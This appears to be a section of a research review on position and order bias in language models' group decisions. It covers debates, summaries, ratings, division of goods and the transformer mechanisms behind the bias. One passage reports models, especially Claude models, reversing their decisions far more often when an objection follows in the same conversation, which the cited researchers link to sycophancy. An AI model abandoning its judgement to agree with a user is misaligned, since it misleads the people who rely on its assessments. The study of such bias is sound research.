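Some debate systems use a judge instead of a vote. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a 2026 survey, 39.1% of the systems have a designated agent review the debate and make the decision. Most of these judges read the full conversation, but some receive only a summary written by another agent.

In such a system, Ana's early message can affect both what Ben writes and how the judge reads the conversation. If the judge gives more weight to later messages, Ana may gain influence over Ben but lose some over the judge. The final decision could then show no advantage for the first speaker even though both effects are present. If the judge favours early messages instead, both effects work in Ana's favour.

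An experiment could separate the effects by varying speaking order and reading order independently. Suppose Ana speaks before Ben in half the conversations and Ben before Ana in the rest. The judge then reads each set of final statements once with Ana's first and once with Ben's first. Comparing the two readings of the same statements measures the effect on the judge, while comparing the two kinds of conversation measures the effect on the speakers.

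Reordering statements works only if each one makes sense on its own. If Ben's message says "I agree with Ana, but it's expensive", putting it before hers makes the conversation hard to follow. A change in the decision might then come from the confusing text rather than from position alone. To avoid this, each person could write a short final statement after the discussion.

### Objecting after the model has decided

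A chatbot may also recommend something before everyone has spoken. Suttle and Lillis tested a similar situation. They asked models to decide each legal case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the opposite result. In one version, the argument came in a new prompt that didn't include the model's earlier decision. In the other, it came as a reply to that decision in the same conversation.

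| Model | Changed its decision in a fresh prompt | Changed its decision in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 74% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 90% |

The Claude models changed their decisions much more often when the objection came as a reply. The researchers link this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, by contrast, were more likely to keep a decision already in the conversation. The same late objection from Chloe could therefore have an advantage with one chatbot and a disadvantage with another.

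In this test, one side argued against the original decision and nobody defended it. Suttle and Lillis expect sycophancy to matter much less when two sides argue, because the model then has no single user's view to follow. But a group member who replies last, after the others have stopped reading, is in much the same position as the user in this experiment.

### Dozens of opinions in one prompt

Larger groups can produce too many opinions to read in full, so a model may first have to summarise them. The summary can affect a later choice by including some people's views and leaving out others. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of the contributors affects whose views a summary represents.

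One study used 25 sets of tweets on topics such as the Grammy Awards. Each set contained 90 tweets, with 30 in each of three varieties of English that the dataset labels African-American, Hispanic-aligned and White-aligned. Seven models wrote five-sentence summaries of the sets. Three versions of the input presented the tweets one group at a time, and a fourth kept the dataset's original mixed order.

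The researchers measured how similar each summary was to the tweets from each group. The fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the three scores. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Order of the tweets | Similarity to White-aligned | Similarity to African-American | Similarity to Hispanic-aligned | Average fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned first | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
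| African-American first | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic-aligned first | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Mixed | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The group that came first had the highest average similarity each time. In the mixed order, the three groups had nearly equal averages. Three other systems, which build summaries by copying sentences from the input, also favoured the first group.

The usual measures of text quality barely changed. The average ROUGE-L score, which compares a summary's wording with that of summaries written by people, was 0.14 or 0.15 in every order. A developer who checked only whether the summaries read well could easily miss the change in representation.

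The models differed widely. BART, an older summarisation model, had a gap of 0.23 when the White-aligned tweets came first and 0.01 in the mixed order. Some older summarisers cut off long inputs, which could remove the last group. This truncation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because LED, a model designed for long documents, also favoured whichever group came first.

Claude 3 Opus had a gap of only 0.05 or 0.06 in all four orders. Its summaries were always most similar to the White-aligned tweets and least similar to the African-American ones, so shuffling the groups would not remove this difference.

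These scores measure how similar texts are, which can reflect style as well as opinion. A summary that copies phrases from the first few tweets may score higher for the group that wrote them without adopting its views. Olabisi and Agrawal also caution that the dialect labels come from location and census data and don't identify the race of individual users. The experiment is good evidence that order affects whose writing shapes a summary, but weaker evidence that it affects whose preferences would win.

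### Grouped and mixed orders

Mixing the tweets can make the groups equal even if the model still favours early positions. Suppose a summariser takes 60% of its content from the first third of the input, 25% from the middle and 15% from the end. Three equally large groups, A, B and C, would receive these shares:

| Order | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opinions, then B's, then C's | 60% | 25% | 15% |
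| Opinions evenly mixed | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the mixed order, each third of the input contains equal numbers of people from all three groups, so the position bias no longer favours any group on average. But a person in the first third still has four times as much influence as a person in the last third, whichever group they belong to.

Olabisi and Agrawal also looked for position bias directly by comparing the words in each summary with those in each tweet. They found no noticeable bias when the tweets were mixed, but strong bias in three of the seven models when the tweets were grouped. They suggest that models favour early text only when it has a similar social or linguistic style.

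A simpler possibility is that the summary draws heavily on the first five tweets and therefore also shares words with other tweets written in the same style. In the grouped order, those tweets are all near the beginning, so the whole first third seems to have influenced the summary. In the mixed order, they are spread throughout the input, so the overlap looks almost even. An experimenter could test this by moving individual tweets while keeping the rest of the input the same.

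The debate experiment shows a similar pattern, except that the answers placed last have the advantage. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the fixed and random orders, but a large gain when they put all the correct answers last. A random order places correct answers early in some debates and late in others, so the advantages tend to cancel out. Sorting the answers by viewpoint reveals the bias because the same side always benefits.

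Real prompts can easily put similar opinions together. A city might paste the emails from one neighbourhood before those from the next, or a campaign might persuade its supporters to comment on the same afternoon. Sorting comments by topic or by support for a proposal has the same effect. In each case, a model's preference for early or late text can become a preference for one group.

Shuffling balances the positions of large groups better than those of small ones. In a random order of 90 opinions, the average position of 30 like-minded people is usually no more than about 4% of the list's length from the middle. For three people, the typical distance is about 16%, so all three can easily end up near the disadvantaged end. Shuffling can't balance the position of a single dissenter within one prompt.

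The same limitation applies to three friends who want three different restaurants. They would have to combine the model's answers from several orderings, whereas someone summarizing 90 tweets can get much of the benefit from a single prompt with the tweets mixed.

### Public deliberation and consensus statements

Governments and citizens' assemblies may need to summarise hundreds of free-form comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests language models on this task, using ten questions on technology, social media and public policy. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, and 18 models produced summaries. The study identifies systematic problems, including order bias and weak coverage of minority views.

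Its scoring method is useful for studying the order of people. A separate model, trained on 3,600 of the 4,500 human assessments collected for the study, compares a summary with one person's opinion at a time. It estimates how well the summary represents that person and how informative, neutral and suitable for policy the summary is. An experimenter could move one opinion from the beginning of the prompt to the end and measure the change in that person's score.

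Averaging the scores at each position can hide the effect of order. Suppose supporters of a proposal do better when they come first and opponents do better when they come last. If half the people at each position are supporters and half are opponents, the average may be the same at every position. The summary would still depend on the order, because putting all the supporters first and all the opponents last would help both sides, and the reverse order would hurt both.

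Opposite effects on different questions could cancel out in the same way, so it would help to report results separately for each question and stance, and for both grouped and mixed orders.

The scoring model is too imprecise to detect every small effect on a single person. Its scores correlated with human assessments at about 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The next-best model reached about 0.20. Repeating the comparison over many people can reduce random errors, but not bias in the scoring model.

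A summary that draws evenly on comments from every part of the input could still cover minorities poorly. If 30 of 300 people oppose a proposal, a summariser might leave them out because they are few, wherever their comments appear. Shuffling the comments can correct an unfair advantage due to their order, but it won't correct a tendency to repeat the majority's view.

Some systems try to write a statement that most people can accept. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes two earlier approaches. Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how much each person would approve of a statement, then used it to train another model to write statements with broad support. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) combines questions to a language model with a formal rule for choosing a representative set of statements.

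If a model predicts each person's approval separately, the prompt doesn't need to include anyone else's opinion. A program can then combine the predictions using a rule that ignores the order of the people, such as adding them up. This keeps that order from affecting the step that compares finished statements.

Writing the statements is a separate step. If the model drafts them from a prompt containing everyone's opinions, early or late contributors may still have more influence over what it proposes. A fair vote can only choose among those drafts, so it can't select a compromise that the model never wrote.

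To test the whole system, an experimenter would have to shuffle the opinions before the drafting step, generate new candidates each time and have the same people judge them. Shuffling only the approval scores would miss any effect on the drafts. The test would also need a baseline of repeated runs with the order unchanged.

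## Tests of group choice from ratings and rankings

Order effects are easier to study with ratings or rankings than with arguments and comments, because an experimenter can calculate how far ahead each option is and which option each rule would choose. Most researchers who have given language models ratings or rankings varied the rule, the wording or the layout of the ratings, not the order of the people. Their results still help show where order could matter.

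### When the prompt states a rule

Order should have little effect on a choice if the prompt states a rule and the model applies it correctly. If the prompt asks for the restaurant with the highest sum of ratings, and only one restaurant has it, two orders can produce different answers only if at least one answer is wrong. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the error rates for the two orders added together.

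Du tested three models, and each made no errors in 500 tries when given a stated rule. Each model's error rate is therefore probably below 0.6%, so reordering should change its choice in at most about 1.2% of such cases. This limit applies to reordered prompts because Du drew the ratings at random, so any rearrangement of a profile was as likely as the original. But each profile had only two people and five options, with one clear winner under each rule.

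In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot and colleagues tested four small models on 1,000 random groups with up to 400 ratings each. Each prompt described one of four rules for choosing a winner: highest sum, highest minimum, highest single rating, or most ratings above a threshold. Phi4 was almost always right with up to 80 ratings, but all four models became less accurate with 100 or more. Across all groups, Phi4 found a correct winner in 83% of cases, Mistral in 73%, and Llama and Gemma in 56% each.

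The layout of the ratings mattered even more in the largest groups. The table shows how often Phi4 found a correct winner.

| Number of ratings | Listed by item | Listed by person | Table with a row per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

These differences come from the layout and don't directly measure the effect of moving a person up or down the list. However, a model that is wrong 84% of the time could have almost any flip rate. In groups with at least 100 ratings, adding three solved examples to the prompt raised Phi4's accuracy from 57% to 85%. If those figures held for profiles with a single winner, the highest possible flip rate would fall from 86% to 30%.

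When items tie, their order can affect which ones a model lists, even if its answer is counted as correct. If eight people rate 50 items at random, more than half of the items typically get the top rating from at least one person, so all of those items tie for first under the highest-single-rating rule. Waterschoot and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included any of the winners. Their prompts asked for all the winners, but Llama listed 1.56 items on average, compared with 2.87 true winners. If Llama tended to leave out winners near the end of the list, it would violate neutrality without lowering its measured accuracy.

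### When the model has to choose a rule

Without a stated rule, no single answer is correct, so an experimenter has to compare the flip rate with the repeat baseline. Du did this for changes in wording, presenting the same 250 profiles as abstract options, restaurants or travel choices and counting how often the choice differed from the one in the first abstract run.

| Model | Abstract options again | Restaurants | Travel |
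|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

Claude's choice changed just as often when the wording stayed the same as when it switched to the restaurant version, so having the highest rate in the restaurant column is not evidence that Claude is the most sensitive to wording. For GPT and Qwen, the restaurant wording raised the rate 7 or 8 points above the repeat baseline. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries. By the same comparison, a flip rate of 20% after reversing two people would be good evidence of an order effect in GPT but not in Claude.

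An average baseline also doesn't show which profiles are unstable. GPT's 8% baseline could come from slight variation on every profile, or from random 50/50 answers on 16% of the profiles and fixed answers on the rest. In the second case, a weak order effect might change answers only on those 16%. Running each profile many times would distinguish the two cases.

The rule that a model seems to follow can depend on the ratings and the instructions. In the cases where GPT named an option, it chose the highest-sum winner 95.5% of the time with artificial ratings but only 55.6% of the time with real film ratings. Telling Qwen that it could choose the rule raised its share of highest-sum choices on the artificial ratings from 59% to 81%. The size of an order effect may therefore also depend on the ratings and the prompt.

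Users can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing the rule themselves. When Du told the models not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they picked an option in only one of 3,600 cases where the rules disagreed. They almost always listed the option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. Once the users answer, the model only has to apply a stated rule.

In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues also didn't tell the models which rule to use. They asked four models for a top-ten list for groups of four people who had rated 25, 50 or 75 items. They then scored how closely each list matched the lists produced by fixed rules, with 1 as a perfect match and the top places counting most. As the number of items rose from 25 to 75, the match with the list of items with the highest total ratings fell from 0.91 to 0.81 for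 Phi4 and from 0.92 to 0.77 for Llama. Arithmetic errors, a different rule or a position bias could all produce such a decline, and these scores can't be used to distinguish between them.

### A test of anonymity without new prompts

The existing answers for Du's artificial profiles allow a rough test of anonymity. Both people's ratings come from the same random process, so swapping them gives an equally likely profile. An anonymous aggregator should therefore choose options that the first person rates higher about as often as options that the second person rates higher. With 600 profiles, the first person's share would usually fall within about four percentage points of 50% by chance. A share of 60% would be strong evidence that the model favours the first person.

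This test could not separate the effect of being listed first from the effect of the label "You", because the first person in Du's example profile is labelled "You". A model trained to help its user might favour that person wherever they were listed. Hosseini and Khanna, discussed below, found that a role can matter by itself, as models divided goods differently when told that they were one of the recipients.

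The same idea works for neutrality. The option with the best ratings is equally likely to have any of the five letters, so a neutral aggregator should choose each letter about 20% of the time. An aggregator that chose A more often than that would be biased towards either the letter or its place.

### Shuffling people when models divide goods

The most direct evidence on the order of people comes from a related task. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to divide several goods as fairly as possible among people who valued them differently. For two of the problems, each with three people, they shuffled the order of the people, the goods, or both. They collected 100 answers per problem from each model and measured how often the original prompt's most common division appeared after a shuffle.

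The table shows the absolute change in that share, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Problem 1: people | Problem 1: goods | Problem 1: both | Problem 2: people | Problem 2: goods | Problem 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 23* | 18* | 2 | 3 | 19* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73* | 19* | 1 | 20* | 1 | 18* |
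| Llama 3 70B | 15* | 51* | 13 | 16* | 6 | 64* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17* | 7 | 21* | 1 | 21* | 15* |

Shuffling only the people had a significant effect in five of the eight tests. The largest effect was on Claude, whose usual division in the first problem fell from 77% of answers to 4%. The order of people had no clear effect on GPT-4o, although the order of goods affected its answers to the first problem. The 100 answers per arrangement show how much answers vary when the order stays the same, as a repeat baseline would.

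Claude's results on the first problem also show that a test that shuffles people and goods together can miss the effects of order. Shuffling only the people changed the share by 73 points and shuffling only the goods changed it by 19, but shuffling both changed it by just 1.

One possible reason for the effect is that the models hand out goods one at a time. Hosseini and Khanna found signs of this in the models' explanations, which described giving goods to people who value them highly. Another of their problems shows how the result of such a method can depend on the order of people.

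| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Persons 1, 2 and 3 each get their favourite remaining good, in that order, they receive goods worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. If Person 3 goes first, followed by Persons 1 and 2, Person 3 gets 50, Person 1 gets 30 and Person 2 gets 25. (This example ignores the money that was also shared out in the original problem.) Nobody has tested whether this effect of the order explains the shuffling results.

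The experiment used only one shuffle of the people per problem, so it can't show whether the first or the last person gains. The models also date from 2024. Each person in a division gets a separate share, whereas friends choosing a restaurant all go to the same place. The results make it more plausible that voter order affects group choices, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah also had models divide goods, using both random values and real ones from the website Spliddit. They listed the values either by person or by good. Listing them by good made the divisions slightly more efficient for all three models. It also made them slightly fairer for Claude and Gemini but slightly less fair for GPT.

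These small differences are consistent with Hosseini and Khanna's large ones. Cookson and colleagues measured average fairness and efficiency over many problems, and those averages can stay the same even when different people do well. For example, if a model always favours the first person in the list, reversing the list changes who benefits but may not change the average unfairness.

### Assistants that serve several users

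Chat software usually has a single "user" role, so a program that serves a group has to put everyone's messages into one block of text and mark who wrote each one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in this situation, marking speakers with the word "says", a colon or XML tags. Comparing these formats tests the effect of how the prompt labels people, but it doesn't test the order in which the prompt lists them.

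Yang, Zhu and colleagues' tasks also differ from choosing a restaurant, because explicit policies determine what the model should do. In one task, the model has to follow a chief executive's instruction over an engineer's conflicting one. In another, it has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. They say they tested compliance with such policies, not preference aggregation in general.

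The chief executive is supposed to have more influence in the first task, so anonymity would be the wrong standard for it. The order of messages could still cause mistakes if a model treats the first message as the most important. An experimenter could check this by moving the chief executive's message from first to last and seeing whether the model still follows it.

Developers can also give the language model a smaller part in the decision. *Consensus vs. Dissent* describes a system in which ordinary code computes recommendations under six rules. A specially trained model then scores each recommendation five times, and the system picks the one with the best average. The model scores the recommendations separately, so they have no order in its prompt. The order of people could still affect the scores, because the prompt also includes the table of everyone's ratings, and it could affect the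 rule that lets members choose in turn.

All these experiments use artificial groups, simulated users or preferences that people gave for another purpose. None measures order effects in a group assistant in everyday use.

### Neural networks trained as voting rules

In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) tested anonymity and neutrality directly, but in small neural networks rather than language models. The networks take a set of rankings encoded as numbers and return one or more winners. Once trained, these networks always give the same output for the same input, so their repeat baseline is zero and any change in output must come from rearranging the input.

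The tests used 400 profiles drawn for each network. The anonymity test shuffled the voters of each profile 50 times, and the network passed only if the winners stayed the same every time. The neutrality test renamed the options in 50 ways, and the winners had to change names accordingly.

The researchers compared three designs:

- A multi-layer perceptron reads all the ballots as one long list of numbers and has separate weights for each place in the list.
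- A convolutional network treats the profile like an image and looks for local patterns in it.
- A word-embedding classifier turns each ballot into a set of numbers and averages these over the voters, so the order of the voters can't matter.

In one experiment, the networks learned to copy plurality, Borda and Copeland, a rule based on head-to-head majorities. All three rules are perfectly anonymous and neutral, but the networks were not. For example, the word-embedding classifier trained on plurality returned exactly the right winners for about 95% of profiles but passed the neutrality test on only about 80%. Part of this gap is due to the tests, since the accuracy test needs one right answer per profile, while the neutrality test needs the answers for 50 rearrangements to agree with the original answer.

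In another experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the networks to satisfy several conditions rather than to copy a voting rule. The conditions included anonymity for the first two designs but not neutrality. They also tried averaging each network's outputs over different orders before picking the winners. The table shows the share of profiles that passed each test, with up to 55 voters and five options.

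| Network | Averaging | Anonymity | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | none | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | all option orders | 89.2% | 100% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | sample of voter and option orders | 89.8% | 86.8% |
| Convolutional network | none | 85.2% | 67.2% |
| Convolutional network | all option orders | 92.2% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | sample of voter and option orders | 86.0% | 86.5% |
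| Word-embedding classifier | none | 100% | 72.5% |
| Word-embedding classifier | all option orders | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are not comparable with flip rates for language models, because a profile fails the anonymity test if even one of 50 shuffles changes the winners. The perceptron failed on 22.2% of profiles, so the share of all shuffles that changed the winners could be anywhere from 0.4%, if only one shuffle of each failing profile did, to 22.2%, if every one did.

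Averaging over every option order guarantees neutrality, and five options have only 120 orders. This averaging also made the first two designs less sensitive to the order of the voters. But 55 voters can be ordered in about 10^73 ways, so the researchers could average over only a small random sample of voter orders, and neither design became fully anonymous.

Training on rearranged examples did not solve the problem either. The researchers renamed the voters or options in profiles from the training data and added the results as new examples. This did not reliably improve anonymity or neutrality more than adding the same number of fresh profiles. In these experiments, only designs or averaging methods that make the output independent of order achieved perfect scores.

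### The missing experiment

None of the results above comes from changing only the order of the people in a prompt that asks a language model for one shared choice. Such an experiment would be fairly simple and could start from profiles with a known winner and lead. For example, Ana could rate X at 9 and Y at 4, while Ben and Cal have identical ratings.

| Ben and Cal's ratings | Total for X | Total for Y | Extra weight Ana needs for X to win |
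|---|---|---|---|
| X 3, Y 6 | 15 | 16 | more than 20% |
| X 2, Y 6 | 13 | 16 | more than 60% |
| X 1, Y 6 | 11 | 16 | more than 100% |

In all three profiles, Y wins under plurality, highest sum and highest minimum, so a choice of X is hard to explain as a preference for one of these rules over another. If putting Ana first makes the model favour X in the first profile but not in the second, and the model roughly adds up the ratings, then being first adds between 20% and 60% to the weight of her ratings. The experiment should also include versions of these profiles with X and Y exchanged on every ballot, because otherwise a preference for the name X could look like a preference for Ana.

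Three people can be listed in six orders. With two orders of the options and two ways of assigning their labels, each prompt has 24 versions, and running each version 20 times takes 480 requests per profile. Also testing every assignment of the three names to the ballots would multiply this by six. The experimenter should test the changes in combination as well as one at a time, because Claude's results on dividing goods show that two effects can cancel out. For larger groups, the experimenter has to use a sample of orders. With eight people, eight orders are enough to put each person in every position once.

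As in the logistic example, comparing probabilities is more sensitive than counting flips. Suppose the model chooses one person's favourite 99% of the time when that person is listed first and 89% of the time when they are listed last. That 10-point gap raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the repeat baseline, and an experimenter would need about 16,000 profiles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing how often that person's favourite wins in the two orders would need only about 85 profiles.

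The experiment should run with and without a stated rule, and with ratings listed both by person and by item. Moving Ana in a list arranged by person moves all her ratings together, while moving her in a list arranged by item moves her rating within each line, which might have a different effect. Film ratings and the values from Spliddit could then show whether the results hold for real preferences.

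A company that runs a group assistant could do a similar test on real requests by listing the members in their usual order for a randomly chosen half of the requests and shuffling them for the other half. If the usual order puts the group's founder first, and the founder's favourite wins more often with that order than with shuffled ones, the founder's place in the prompt is affecting the choice.

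## Why position affects a model's choice

Shuffling the people can show that order changes a group choice, but explaining why requires looking inside the model. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process a prompt in a series of layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that only two operations in a transformer, causal attention and position encoding, depend on the order of the text. Training shapes how the model uses that order.

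### Causal attention

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in every layer. Attention updates a token's list with information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. It is causal when this information can come only from the token itself and earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, access to later tokens during training would reveal the answer.

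Suppose a prompt lists the ratings of Ana, Ben and Chloe and ends with the question of where they should eat.

- The model encodes Ana's ratings without any information about the others. Her 9 for the noodle bar has the same representation whether Chloe loves the place or hates it.
- Ben's ratings can draw on Ana's, so the representation of his 9 can include the fact that they agree.
- Chloe's ratings can draw on both, so her 1 can stand out as a sharp disagreement.
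- The question at the end can draw on all three people.

If Chloe moves to the top, there are no ratings above her 1 for the model to contrast it with. The model can still access every rating when it answers, but its representations of them are different.

Causal attention also gives early text more routes to the answer. In a crude model, the ratings from Ana, Ben and Chloe and the final question form four blocks, and each layer replaces every block with an equal mix of itself and all earlier blocks. After one layer, the question block contains a quarter of each. The second layer again mixes all four blocks equally, but Ana's ratings now make up all of her own block, half of Ben's, a third of Chloe's and a quarter of the question's. Ana's share of the question block therefore rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 52%.

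| Layers | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 3, with each block keeping half its old content | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of causal attention with bounded weights, the first token's influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. That token usually belongs to the system prompt, not to Ana. But later positions also tend to lose influence faster, which would put Chloe at a disadvantage.

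Real transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's old representation instead of replacing it. The last row of the table simulates this. Residual connections preserve the question's influence because the question comes last, but Chloe still has less influence than Ana or Ben. Residual connections alone therefore don't explain why a model would favour the last person when other text follows the ratings.

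The pattern exists before a model is trained. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly each position affected the final position in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Influence was high at the beginning, low in the middle and very high at the last token. The trained version of the model had the same broad U-shape, plus peaks at the boundaries between documents.

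In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested a similar theory on ten trained models by comparing its predictions with measurements of how much each token affected the next-token probability. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections, on a scale where 1 means that the theory predicts all the influence at the wrong end of the text. When they strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards earlier or later tokens in all 24 comparisons.

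These measurements cover only influence on the next token in ordinary text. A model could be sensitive to Ana's ratings without giving them extra weight in a group choice. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that influence translates directly into task performance.

### Position encodings

Position encodings give the attention step information about where tokens are. One method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens by a fixed amount for each token of distance between them. The more common RoPE rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Both tend to give nearby text more weight, which would help the last person in the list because that person is closest to the answer.

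In a single layer with ALiBi, attention falls off roughly as e^(−m × distance). Over many layers, the extra routes from early text counteract this decay. Wu and colleagues find that, in their simplified model, influence after t layers peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With 24 layers and m = 0.1, that is about 228 tokens. If each person's ratings take 20 tokens, three people all fall well within that distance, and Ana, the farthest away, has the most influence. With 40 people, the peak falls around the 11th or 12th person from the end. The same model could therefore favour the first person in a small group and someone in the middle of a large one.

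Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find the matching item among eight. The correct item was equally likely to be in any position in the training examples, so the training data did not favour any position. Even so, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards early items. The position encodings ALiBi and RoPE both reduced this bias, and ALiBi reduced it more.

Chowdhury shows that RoPE has almost no effect on the U-shape in an untrained model, because rotating random numbers produces equally random numbers. RoPE's bias towards nearby text must therefore depend on what the model learns.

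### Changing attention inside the model

Wang and colleagues changed both operations in existing models without retraining them. Their method, PINE, treats parts of the prompt whose order should not matter, such as two answers a judge must compare, as separate segments.

1. Tokens in each segment can draw on all the other segments, including later ones. The order of words within a segment still matters.
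2. The model calculates how relevant the segments are to one another, without using their positions.
3. Each segment treats itself as the last one and the most relevant of the others as the nearest, wherever they are in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues prove that the output is then the same for every order of the segments. The table shows how often several judges picked the better of two answers to reasoning problems.

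| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | PINE, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 91.3% |

This is strong evidence that order affects the answer through causal attention and position encodings, but weaker evidence about why a judge favours the first answer over the second. A model that receives no information about order can't have a position bias, so PINE would remove the bias even if training had created it.

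In another test, Wang and colleagues stopped the second answer from drawing on the first but kept the position encodings. If causal attention favours the first answer and RoPE the second, this change should help the second. Llama-3-8B did switch to favouring the second answer, with an accuracy of 43.7% when the better answer came first and 66.7% when it came second. But in Qwen1.5-7B, the advantage of the first answer grew from 8 points to 17. The change had opposite effects in the two models, so an explanation based only on these two opposing biases is incomplete.

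PINE could treat each person's ratings as a segment, which would make a group choice independent of voter order. Names and wording could still give some people more weight than others. In an early version, Wang and colleagues added up relevance over all the tokens in a segment, but this replaced the position bias with a bias towards length, which in a group would favour whoever wrote the most. They switched to an average to avoid this. PINE took about twice as long as normal processing with two segments and eight times as long with 20.

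### Separating labels from positions

An experimenter can separate label effects from position effects by moving the labels and the options independently.

| Version | First line | Second line | Choice if the model favours the first line | Choice if it favours "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: noodle bar | B: pizzeria | noodle bar | noodle bar |
| Labels exchanged | B: noodle bar | A: pizzeria | noodle bar | pizzeria |
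| Lines exchanged | B: pizzeria | A: noodle bar | pizzeria | noodle bar |
| Restaurants exchanged | A: pizzeria | B: noodle bar | pizzeria | pizzeria |

The last version is the usual swap test, and it can't separate the two causes.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes two tests on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the option letters, so that B could appear on any line, changed the overall bias little, but removing the letters reduced it notably. The researchers concluded that the letters were a main cause of the bias and that the effects of position were irregular. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes the shuffling result, because the effect of shuffling varied widely between models. When rare symbols replaced the letters, the models still favoured certain symbols, and the bias changed unpredictably.

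Position plays a larger role in later results. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models picked among four legal answers without seeing the question. With every set of labels, Claude Sonnet picked the last answer more often than the 25% expected from an even spread, at rates from 31% to 48%. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports results on JudgeBench, a test of models as judges. One model's verdicts were consistent in 79.0% of cases when only the labels changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed.

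That model had already been trained to resist order effects, with labels and positions changed together. On another test, it was 87.2% consistent when both changed, but only 62.8% when just the labels changed and 66.9% when just the order changed. Training had made it stable mainly under the combined change used in training.

Removing the letter labels isn't a reliable fix either. When models wrote their own multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), removing the labels made them put the correct answer first more often.

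### What models learn about position

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words to test whether the training task alone could produce position effects. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few words recalled words near the end better. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall was best at the ends of the list and worst in the middle.

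The preference for the beginning of the list also depended on the model's architecture. T5, which can read its input in both directions, learned to recall the whole list without this preference. In the other models, the first tokens of a text often received a lot of attention even when they carried little meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. Disrupting these sinks removed the preference for the beginning and harmed recall of the whole list, but did not affect recall of the last few words.

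Wu and colleagues' experiments support the idea that position bias depends on both architecture and training data. Their networks showed U-shaped accuracy only when they had position encodings and the correct item was always first or last in the training examples. Networks with causal attention but no position encodings learned the bias towards the first item but not the one towards the last. The U-shaped influence in an untrained model therefore doesn't by itself determine which positions a trained model will favour.

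Later training can also change the direction of a bias. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge of written texts that favoured the second of two responses after its initial fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50%, but it still varied from batch to batch until the researchers added a correction for position bias.

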